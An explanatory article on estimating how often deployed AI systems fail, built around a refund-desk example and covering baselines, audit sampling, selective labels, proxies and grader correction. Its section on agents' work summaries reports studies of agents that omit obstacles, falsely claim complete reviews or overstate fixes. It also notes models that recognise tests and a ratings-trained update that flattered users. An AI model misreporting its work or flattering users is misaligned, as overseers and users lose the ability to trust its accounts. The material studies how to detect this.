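# Learning how reliable an AI system is from real use: staged release, monitoring and the limits of anecdotes

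## Failure rates, baselines and why tests before launch are not enough

The reliability of an AI system in use depends on how often it fails at the job people give it and how much harm those failures do. Organisations now use AI in customer service, insurance claims, clinics, coding and driving. They can learn part of what they need to know from tests before launch, but they have to learn the rest from real cases, through complaints, logs, samples that people check, and comparisons with how they did the work before. This evidence is easy to misread. A manager can condemn a good system because of its worst reported failure, or trust a reassuring dashboard when the complaints are right.

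Suppose a retailer's refund desk handles 50,000 requests a month. Staff get 4% of them wrong, or 2,000 a month. An AI system deciding the same requests gets 2% wrong, or 1,000 a month. Nobody at the retailer knows either figure at the outset. Then the AI gets one refund badly wrong, the customer posts the exchange online, and it goes viral. The manager can't tell from the post how well the AI handled the other 49,999 requests that month.

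The post proves that the AI can fail and documents one way it does, but it shows very little about how often it fails. It would look the same if the AI had made one mistake that month or five thousand, and someone could have written a similar post about many of the staff's 2,000 wrong decisions.

### Counting failures

A failure here is an output or action that breaks a standard written down in advance for that task. For the refund desk, the standard is the refund policy, written in enough detail that two people checking the same case would usually agree. If the policy forbids a refund, paying it is a failure and refusing it is not, regardless of how the customer reacts.

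The failure rate is the number of failures in a stated period divided by the exposure, which is the number of cases in which a failure could have occurred. If the AI handles all 50,000 requests and makes 1,000 wrong decisions, its failure rate is 2%. If it handles only 10,000 of them and makes the same number of wrong decisions, the rate is 10%.

Whether an error rate of 2% is good depends on the baseline, which is the error rate for the same work done without the AI system or by the version it replaces. Here the baseline is 4%, so the retailer gets 1,000 fewer wrong decisions a month with the AI. Many organisations never make this comparison. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of people who build agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps with software tools on their own. Only 39% of those with an agent in live or pilot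 use compared it with existing software or human work, and 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed.

A failure rate also counts all failures equally, so it needs to be paired with severity, which is how much harm or cost one failure causes. If the AI's wrong decisions are on average more than twice as severe as the staff's, its 1,000 mistakes do more damage in total than the staff's 2,000, and it loses its advantage.

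A failure rate can depend heavily on its denominator. Suppose the 50,000 requests come from 20,000 customers, and each wrong decision affects a different customer. Then the same failures in the same month affect 2% of requests and 5% of customers. In real data the gap can be much wider. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test in which an agent attempts AI research projects, about 85% of the agent's tool calls (single commands to other software) ran without error. The agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, and it beat the best existing method on the main sub-task in 1 of 15 full runs. An honest report could therefore give the failure rate as 15%, 73.5% or 93%. These figures differ in what counts as a failure as well as in what they divide by, so a rate means little unless both are stated.

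A task with more steps has more chances to fail. Suppose a refund takes ten steps, such as finding the order, checking the date and issuing the payment, and each step independently fails 1% of the time. The chance that all ten go right is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904, so about 9.6% of refunds fail. To bring the failure rate for the whole refund down to 2%, each step could fail only about once in 500 times. If a task had a hundred steps, each with the same 1% failure rate, it would fail about 63% of the time.

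That sum depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. The share of tasks that fail could range from 1%, if the errors always fell on the same refunds, to 10%, if no two fell on the same refund. An agent that notices an error and retries the step also fails less often than the formula predicts. Still, most teams keep the chain short. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and the teams they interviewed cited the unpredictability of the agents' planning as one reason.

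### What reliability means

Engineers have an older and stricter definition of reliability. IEEE's *Software Reliability*, from the engineers' professional body, defines it as the probability that software performs its required functions without failure for a specified period under specified operating conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute, uses a nearly identical definition from an international standard. On the refund desk, the AI has about even odds of handling 34 requests in a row without a failure, and the staff have about even odds of handling 17. Neither has a realistic chance of going a whole month without one. The probability of a failure-free month is the right measure for a reactor's shutdown system, but it is useless for a refund desk, where the failure rate is more informative.

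Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the definition also requires a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. They argue that AI agents in general have none of the three. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, or encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. A refund desk is an easier case because it has a written policy and a fairly steady stream of requests.

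Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure how agents behave along four dimensions, which they draw from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same result when it meets the same case again? They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that approves a valid refund on three attempts out of five scores 0.04. One that fails all five scores a perfect 1, because the measure deliberately ignores whether the agent is any good.
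- Robustness: does performance hold up when a tool breaks, a data format changes or a user words the request differently? The score is accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.
- Predictability: does the agent's stated confidence match how often it is right, and is that confidence higher on the tasks it gets right?
- Safety, in a narrow sense: how often does the agent break a rule, such as refunding more than the customer paid, and how bad is the breach?

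The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stands apart, since an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also paraphrased the instructions, injected tool faults, altered data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. A language model judged the rule breaches.

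Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation on the airline test.

How far reliability seems to lag behind accuracy depends on the scale. Claude 3 Haiku, an early 2024 model, has 20.5% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.70 in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The much newer GPT-5.5 has 79.5% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.89 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Measured as distance from a perfect score, the accuracy shortfall shrank by a factor of 3.9 and the reliability shortfall by a factor of 2.7, so reliability improved more slowly but still improved substantially. The evidence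 of a lag is stronger on GAIA, where Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers have not published results for later models.

In *New Paper*, their account for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a straight-line projection of an earlier round of results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will follow that line, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. They also address the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. A model with 100% accuracy would trivially be reliable, but below that, two systems with the same failure rate can pose quite different problems. Suppose the refund AI has a 2% failure rate. If all its mistakes involve gift purchases, the manager can send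 those to staff, but that kind of rule won't work if the mistakes could involve any purchase and change from run to run.

### Why a test score does not settle the rate in use

Test cases are rarely a random sample of real ones. Suppose the refund AI gets 1% of ordinary requests wrong and 11% of awkward ones (gifts, part returns, lost parcels). If one live request in ten is awkward, its failure rate in use is 2%. A test set with no awkward cases would give a rate of 1%. A careful team that made half its test cases awkward would measure 6%. Comparing that with the staff's 4%, the team might drop a system that would halve the number of mistakes. NIST advises pairing accuracy figures with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, but few teams have such a set. Of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, 15 had no benchmark set and relied on live comparisons,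 user feedback and monitoring.

Tests can also be faulty. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because the other 24 had problems, which Princeton's *Benchmark* page describes. Some answer keys were wrong, for example, and others contradicted the airline's own policy. Every model's accuracy rose once those tasks were removed. GAIA had flaws that could have inflated scores instead, because agents could find the answers in a stray file or on websites that hosted them. The researchers closed those routes before the final round. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

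An agent's results also vary between runs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat the same desktop computing tasks. One agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% of them all ten times. A vendor could quote either number.

In a three-run version of the experiment, the GPT-5 agent succeeded on 57.6% of attempts and solved 45.4% of tasks all three times. If every task had the same independent 57.6% chance of success, the agent would have solved only 19% all three times, so the failures must cluster in particular tasks. Removing the randomness from how a model picks its words helped two of the smaller models tested and hurt a third. Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers spelled out what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved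 all three times rose to 57.6%. A vague refund policy is probably itself a source of unreliability. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers run such systems repeatedly, do more runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious, and set minimum results beforehand.

Users also adapt. Some customers will discover which wording gets a refund approved and tell others, and staff who used to double-check large payments may stop once the AI seems dependable. A test set written before launch cannot contain requests from people who have learned how the system behaves. Wording alone can affect performance. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased the instructions on GAIA without changing their meaning, several models did markedly worse, though most of the leading models coped well with rephrasing on the airline test.

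Finally, the rest of an AI system can change while the model stays the same. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. An executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic eventually traced the trouble to three changes in the product around the model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Each change affected different traffic at different times, so users reported very different symptoms. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, had not changed, so a test of the model alone would have missed the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a similar case from August and September 2025, when the effects of three infrastructure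 bugs first looked like normal variation in Claude's answers.

A refund AI depends on the order database, the current policy text, the payment system and the staff who take over difficult cases. The retailer's customers experience the failure rate of this whole system. The surrounding process can also bring that rate below the one measured in tests, for instance where a person approves each payment.

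### Four questions, in order

The refund desk manager first has to find the record of the viral request and check it against the policy, since the decision may have been correct and the post misleading. The next step is to estimate how often the system makes wrong decisions. Many customers who get a wrong decision never complain, so someone has to check a random sample of the month's requests, which will give a range rather than an exact figure. The manager then needs to compare this with the staff's failure rate on the same kinds of request, which may be hard to recover if nobody measured it before the switch. The manager should wait for these results before deciding whether to keep the system, repair it, limit it to certain requests or hand the work back to staff. A manager who skips to that decision under pressure from a viral post may hand the work back to staff and double the number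 of wrong decisions.

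## Recording outcomes and finding the failures nobody reports

The manager can check the viral refund against the policy only if the system recorded the refund itself, not just the conversation.

Suppose a customer writes to a retailer that a kettle arrived cracked and attaches a photo. The order is 34 days old. The retailer's policy allows refunds for 30 days, or for a year if the item is faulty. The AI misses the photo, applies the 30-day limit and refuses the refund. Three days later the customer phones, and a member of staff reverses the refusal. The kettle reaches the warehouse the following week, and an inspector confirms the crack.

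| Part of the record | The kettle case | Why staff need it later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The message, the photo, and the order data and policy text as they stood that day | To judge the decision on the information available at the time |
| Version | The model, its instructions and the tools it could use | To see whether failures began with a particular change |
| Output | A refusal citing the 30-day limit | To compare the decision with the policy |
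| Action | The system emailed the refusal and paid nothing | To catch cases where the software did something other than what the AI decided |
| Human correction | Staff reversed the refusal on day 3 because the item was faulty | To tell a corrected mistake from a goodwill payment |
| Later outcome | An inspector confirmed the crack on day 10 | To supply the outcome label, the verdict on whether the decision was right |

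These entries come from several systems, such as the helpdesk, the payment software and the warehouse database, so all the entries for a case need the same case number. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties practitioners face. Their review for NIST, which drew on 87 papers and three workshops, describes best practice in monitoring as "nascent". The version entry has to cover everything that can change, not just the model, since the six weeks of trouble with Claude Code came from the product around the model.

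The log must also include the cases that nobody questions, because they make up most of the exposure. Cases with no known outcome need their own label. A dashboard that counts every refusal as correct until it is overturned would have counted the kettle refusal as correct for three days, and indefinitely if the customer had given up. The retailer has to keep these records for as long as outcomes can still come in, which may be awkward when they contain personal data. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

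### Customers who never complain

Suppose the refund AI approves 40,000 of the month's 50,000 requests and refuses 10,000. It gets 1,000 decisions wrong, approving 400 requests it should have refused and refusing 600 it should have approved. Customers rarely complain about a refund they didn't deserve. If one in ten of the wrongly refused customers complains, the company gets 60 complaints. The other 9,400 refusals are correct, but if 3% of those customers complain anyway, the company gets another 282.

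If staff investigated all 342 complaints, they would find only 60 of the 1,000 failures. Because most of the complaints are unfounded, the manager could easily and wrongly decide that the AI is fine and the customers are difficult. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain, so the retailer could halve it by making the complaint form harder to find.

An audit sample avoids this problem. A computer picks cases at random from the full log, and someone who can't see the AI's decision applies the policy to each one. If the file contains enough to settle each case, a sample of 500 requests will turn up about ten failures on average, whether or not the customers noticed them. If a supervisor picks the interesting cases instead, the sample won't give a reliable failure rate for all requests.

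Some teams combine random checks with targeted ones. Among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, all those that used a language model as a grader also used human reviewers. The grader gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without that sample, no expert would see the mistakes in responses the grader had scored with high confidence.

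### Outcomes that arrive months later

Developers can often check a coding agent's work quickly by running tests. Pan and colleagues found that most agents have no such quick check. One team they interviewed runs an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks. The team learns of mistakes only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays to a patient's approval.

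When outcomes take time to appear, a new system looks better than it is. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month, and 6% of them default at a steady pace over their first year. Each month's batch then produces five defaults a month. After six months the lender has made 6,000 loans, with the oldest batch six months old and the newest one month old. It has recorded 105 defaults, a rate of 1.75%. The count is correct, but most of the defaults haven't happened yet. If the lender is growing quickly, new loans make up more of the total and the rate is even lower.

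The lender should compare loans at the same age. For example, it could compare the share of its January loans that had defaulted after six months with the same figure for loans its staff approved a year earlier. This comparison is fair but slow. Early signs such as a missed first payment can help, provided the lender checks on older loans that they predict default.

### Reviewers who approve without reading

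Pan and colleagues, who collected their data between April and November 2025, found that human checking was the most common way to evaluate the 86 deployed systems in their survey. Only 31 people answered that question. Of these, 74% (about 23) relied on human checking and 52% used model graders, with many using both. The respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The researchers advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Still, the results fit their other findings that most teams made no comparison with a non-AI baseline and most had no benchmark set, so for many of these teams the main safeguard is the person who approves the output.

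People assigned to review an AI's decisions may not read them. Suppose staff at a refund desk must approve each AI decision before it takes effect. The AI gets 2% of decisions wrong, but staff overturn only 0.5%, so they catch at most a quarter of its mistakes. A manager who doesn't know the AI's error rate may take the rare corrections as proof that it is nearly perfect.

The retailer can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. If the manager slips 50 wrong decisions into the queue and reviewers approve 35 of them, the reviewers are catching about 30%. The software has to stop the planted decisions from reaching customers, and the planted mistakes need to resemble real ones, or the test will overstate how many real mistakes reviewers catch. The retailer can also give a random share of approved cases to a second person who doesn't know the first verdict. Review times help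 too, although four seconds may be enough for a simple case. Until the retailer has done some of this, it shouldn't use a reviewer's approval as an outcome label.

### Agents that leave out what went wrong

An agent usually ends a task with a summary of what it did, but this summary can omit problems, which makes it an unreliable outcome label. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models matched their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety report, expects such tests to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs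 than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

Other companies' models have the same problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, such as for a security audit of a billing service. The files all fit in each model's working memory. The researchers checked each agent's action log to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as opened even if the agent had read only one distinctive line. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In about 53% of those incomplete runs it falsely claimed a full review, in about 28% it didn't mention the gap, and in only about 20% it admitted the gap.

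Some models misled users mainly through false claims, others mainly by omission. When its review was incomplete, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review only 10% of the time, the lowest share of any model, but it left the gap unmentioned 66% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never stayed silent about a gap, but it made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete reviews. A checker who looked only for false statements would rate Grok-4.6 the most honest, although it misled users more often overall than Claude Opus 5 did. To catch omissions, the checker needs to compare the agent's report with a list of what the agent was supposed to do.

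The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

The problem also occurs in real work, not just in tests like the review tasks. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from a random sample of SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared the reports with the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged the agent and it had admitted the problem, overstated success was by far the most common type. One agent said it had fixed a database's missing tables, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared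 because the new code was discarding every instruction meant to create the tables. Sorting out a problem like this took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used the same collection and found severe overselling in only 1.8% of sessions. Most of the gap between 37% and 1.8% probably comes from how failure was defined. Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, while Zhang counted only cases that were blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences. Both standards are reasonable, so a manager could reassure or alarm the board by choosing which figure to report. The setting also matters, as the rate of severe overselling was 0.1% in coding work at Zhang's own organisation, Transluce.

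The refund desk can avoid much of this by taking its labels from the systems that carry out the work. If the AI writes "refund issued" in its notes, the retailer should check the payment system for the payment. The retailer also needs to log every action the AI takes. Yang and colleagues built an automated detector for misleading reports that performed well on real ones, but it works by comparing the report with the log of actions, so it can't work without that log.

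### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

An audit sample works when a checker can tell from the file whether the decision was right, which isn't always possible. For example, a lender sees whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If it turns down someone who would have repaid, nothing later will reveal the mistake. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave this problem its name. A million more approved loans would not solve it, because the refused applicants may differ from the approved ones in ways the lender's data doesn't capture.

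The refund desk can have the same problem. Suppose many claims depend on whether an item is faulty, which only a warehouse inspection can settle, and inspectors check only items from approved refunds. They will find the 400 wrong approvals among 40,000, a failure rate of 1%, but not the 600 wrong refusals, because customers still have those items.

The remedy is to reverse the AI's decision in a small random share of cases. The retailer picks 5% of the requests that the AI wants to refuse, or 500 a month, and approves them anyway. The items come back, and inspectors find that about 30 of the claims were valid. Each refusal had a 1 in 20 chance of being picked, so each one picked stands for 20, and the 30 wrong refusals represent about 600. Inspectors check every request the AI approved, so each of those counts once. Adding the 400 failures among them gives an estimate of 1,000 failures in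 50,000 requests, which matches the true rate of 2%. If the retailer pooled the inspections without weights, it would get 430 failures in 40,500 cases, or about 1.1%.

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If *p* is a case's chance of selection, each failure found counts as 1/*p* failures, and dividing the total by the number of all cases gives the estimated failure rate. The log therefore has to record the AI's intended decision, the action the retailer took instead, and *p*. The estimate is right on average, but in any single month it depends on luck. Inspectors might find 20 valid claims or 40, which would put the overall estimate at 1.6% or 2.4%. If the share selected were 1% instead of 5%, each valid claim found would count as 100 failures, and the estimate would vary much more from month to month.

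Learning this costs the retailer about $18,800 a month, before postage and inspection. About 470 of the 500 refunds, at $40 each, go to customers who shouldn't get one under the policy. The retailer could spend less by approving 20% of the borderline refusals and 2% of the clear ones, then counting each mistake found as 5 if the refusal was borderline and 50 if it was clear. This works well if most of the mistakes are borderline, but each one found among the clear refusals will move the estimate by 50.

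Random selection also has ethical limits. The retailer bears the cost of an undeserved refund itself, but when a lender approves a risky loan at random, the borrower may end up with a debt they can't pay and a damaged credit record. Refusing qualified applicants at random would be worse, and a hospital can't send home a random share of the patients it believes need treatment to see how they get on. An organisation should randomise only where either decision is defensible, limit the stakes, and cover any losses itself where it can. The cases it excludes have no chance of selection, so weighting can't correct for their absence, and the organisation should report that its failure rate doesn't cover them.

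Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs no new experiment. Some judges grant bail more readily than others. If judges receive broadly similar cases, the most lenient judge's releases show what happens to defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained. A lender whose loan officers differ in strictness could use the same approach. It provides no information about people whom even the most lenient officer refuses.

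### Proxy measures

True outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, so managers also watch proxy measures, which are easy to record and stand in for the outcome. Four proxies are common in customer service, and each can improve while the service gets worse.

A thumbs-up records that a customer was pleased, so the refund AI could get more of them by paying claims that the policy forbids. Customers who rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't. Ratings can do more harm when a developer trains a model on them. OpenAI trained a GPT-4o update partly on user ratings, and the update turned out to flatter users.

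The share of calls not transferred to staff is supposed to show how many problems the AI solves by itself. But it also goes up if the retailer makes the option to speak to a person harder to find, or if callers hang up in frustration.

The count of closed tickets is just as easy to inflate. If the software closes a ticket after 24 hours of silence and the customer opens another one that closes the same way, one unsolved problem counts as two closed tickets.

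Repeat contact within seven days is usually more informative, because it reflects what customers do after the conversation ends. But the repeat-contact rate also falls when customers give up or dispute the charge with their bank instead. If the AI promises a refund within ten days and the money never arrives, the customer has no reason to call until the seven days are over. The retailer will also miss a repeat contact if the customer phones the first time and emails the second, unless the log links the two.

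The retailer can test a proxy, such as repeat contact, against its audit sample. Suppose that over six months staff audit 3,000 cases and find 60 failures. Within seven days, 24 of those 60 customers (40%) got in touch again, compared with 294 of the 2,940 customers whose cases were sound (10%). A repeat contact is a useful reason to look at a case, since it is four times as common after a failure. But the number of repeat contacts is a poor measure of the number of failures, because only 24 of the 318 repeat contacts followed a failure, and 36 of the 60 failures led to no repeat contact. The manager should run this test again whenever the system changes, and especially after setting a target for the proxy, since staff and developers can then meet the target without improving the service.

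## Estimating a failure rate from samples and automated graders

Suppose staff audit 1,000 random requests from the month's log and find 20 wrong decisions. The AI's estimated failure rate is then 2.0%, but another random 1,000 requests could easily have contained 14 failures or 27, so the manager needs a range as well as an estimate.

For yes-or-no outcomes like these, a good choice is the Wilson interval. Let *p* be the share of sampled cases that failed, *n* the number of cases, and *z* a constant that equals 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is:

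( p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

With 20 failures in 1,000 cases, the range runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, or roughly 650 to 1,530 wrong decisions a month. Even the top of that range is below the staff's 4%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.1% to 2.9%, which is close enough here. But if the sample contains no failures, its range has zero width, as if the manager could be certain that the AI never fails.

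*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares many such methods on simulated and real test results and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data. It warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, because its intervals were too narrow for most samples of under 100 cases.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If a hundred auditors each drew their own random sample and computed an interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true rate. The manager can't tell whether this month's interval does. The interval also accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, so if the checkers misread the policy, the true rate could be far outside it.

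If 2% of the sample fails, 500 cases give a range of 1.1% to 3.6% for the failure rate, and 4,000 cases give 1.6% to 2.5%. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many cases. The total number of requests hardly matters, so a sample of 1,000 would be about as informative if the desk handled five million requests a month.

### When the sample contains no failures

Suppose the auditors also look for a worse failure, in which the AI sends a customer someone else's personal details. They find none in 1,000 cases.

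If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a sample has no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A thousand clean cases therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 150 leaks a month. If the AI leaks details once in 10,000 requests, or five times a month, the audit has a 90% chance of finding nothing. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, staff would have to check 30,000 requests and find no leaks.

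The problem is much harder for failures that kill people. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, starts from the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. With 10,000 cars it would take about six weeks, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

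Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than setting an upper bound on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true rate requires observing about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² is about 96. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Precision depends on the number of failures observed, so a safer car needs more miles. The refund desk would also need about 96 failures to get within 20%, but at a 2% failure rate it would find them by auditing about 4,800 requests.

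More common harms are easier to measure. The US had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would show that a fleet was no worse. Using injuries to predict deaths requires assuming that a car that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, objects that this approach ignores everything about a car except its mileage. It proposes asking instead how much safe driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have from their precautions during development. That seems more realistic, but the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on the initial confidence. The figure of 275 million miles is best read as the distance needed when mileage is the only evidence.

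### Cases that go wrong together

All these calculations assume that cases fail independently. Suppose the auditors save time by picking 50 products at random and checking 20 requests for each. If the policy is unclear about one product, the AI may get many of that product's requests wrong, so 20 requests about the same product are less informative than 20 about different ones.

The design effect measures how much information the sample loses. If each group contains *m* cases and the correlation between two cases in the same group is ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. ρ is 0 if the cases are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The m − 1 is there because each case partly repeats the information in the m − 1 others in its group.

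With 20 requests per product and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 1,000 requests give only as much information as about 345 independent ones. Twenty failures still give an estimate of 2.0%, but the range widens to between 1.0% and 4.1%, so the manager can no longer rule out that the AI fails as often as the staff. If the sample contained no failures, the upper bound would be about 0.9% instead of 0.3%.

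When cases are related, analysts can also resample whole groups instead of individual cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. Because pairs from the same paper are related, the researchers randomly resampled whole papers 10,000 times and measured how much the result varied.

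The refund desk can avoid the problem when estimating a single month's rate by picking each request separately from the full log. But the problem returns if the manager uses that rate to predict next month's, because one badly worded policy change could cause hundreds of wrong decisions at once.

### Why a good grader can report twice the true rate

Staff may be able to check 1,000 requests a month, while a language model can check all 50,000. Researchers often call such an automated grader an "LLM judge". Suppose it flags 80% of wrong decisions (a sensitivity of 80%) and 3% of sound ones (a specificity of 97%).

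| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sound decisions | 1,470 | 47,530 | 49,000 |
| Total | 2,270 | 47,730 | 50,000 |

The grader flags 4.5% of requests, more than twice the true failure rate, which makes the AI look worse than the staff. Only 35% of the flags are correct, because sound decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 and mistakenly flagging even a small share of the sound ones produces many false flags.

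Grading more requests doesn't correct the grader's bias. With 50,000 graded requests, the usual 95% interval around the raw figure is 4.4% to 4.7%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. The grader's overall accuracy, 96.7% here, doesn't help either, because a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

The flags are still useful for finding mistakes to fix. A reviewer who opens flagged cases will find a wrong decision about one time in three, compared with one in 50 for random cases.

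### Correcting the count

If the retailer knows how often the grader errs, it can work backwards to the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for disease screening, where an imperfect test creates the same problem. Let θ be the true failure rate and *q* the share of cases that the grader flags. The flags come from real failures and from false alarms:

q = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

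Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund desk, this is (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0154 ÷ 0.77, which is 2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a more intuitive version of the same formula. This version subtracts the false-alarm rate (3%) from the share of cases flagged (4.54%), then divides the result by the difference between the grader's flag rates on real failures (80%) and on sound cases (3%).

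The weakness is that the retailer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human checks. Suppose it uses the 1,000 audited requests, of which 20 were failures. With 980 sound cases, the estimated specificity could easily be off by a percentage point. An estimate of 96% would give a corrected failure rate of 0.7%, while 98% would give 3.3% and 95% would give a negative rate.

The estimate of sensitivity is much rougher because it rests on only 20 failures. If the grader caught 16 of them, the 95% range for its sensitivity is 58% to 92%. But when failures are rare, false alarms cause most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate. The range for sensitivity would move that rate only between about 2.8% and 1.7%.

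Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes both kinds of uncertainty. Before small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of graded cases, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and failed cases that people checked. For the refund desk, the result is 2.0%, plus or minus about 1.45 percentage points. The 1,000 human checks alone give a narrower margin of plus or minus 0.87 points, so in this example the retailer would do better to ignore the grader's 50,000 labels.

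That can happen with real graders too. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from human labels alone, although the stronger judges came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the grader then flags sound and failed cases at the same rate and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity produce large errors in the corrected failure rate. The correction is also wrong if the grader behaves differently on live cases than on the ones people checked, for example because the checked cases were old, obvious mistakes.

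A grader that is adequate when positive cases are common may be useless when they are rare. The GPT-5.4 grader in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, slightly better than the refund desk's grader. But the specificity came from 94 pairs, so its 95% range is about 91% to 99%. That may be precise enough when a large share of cases are positive, but if the true failure rate were 2%, the uncertainty about false alarms would be several times larger than the failure rate.

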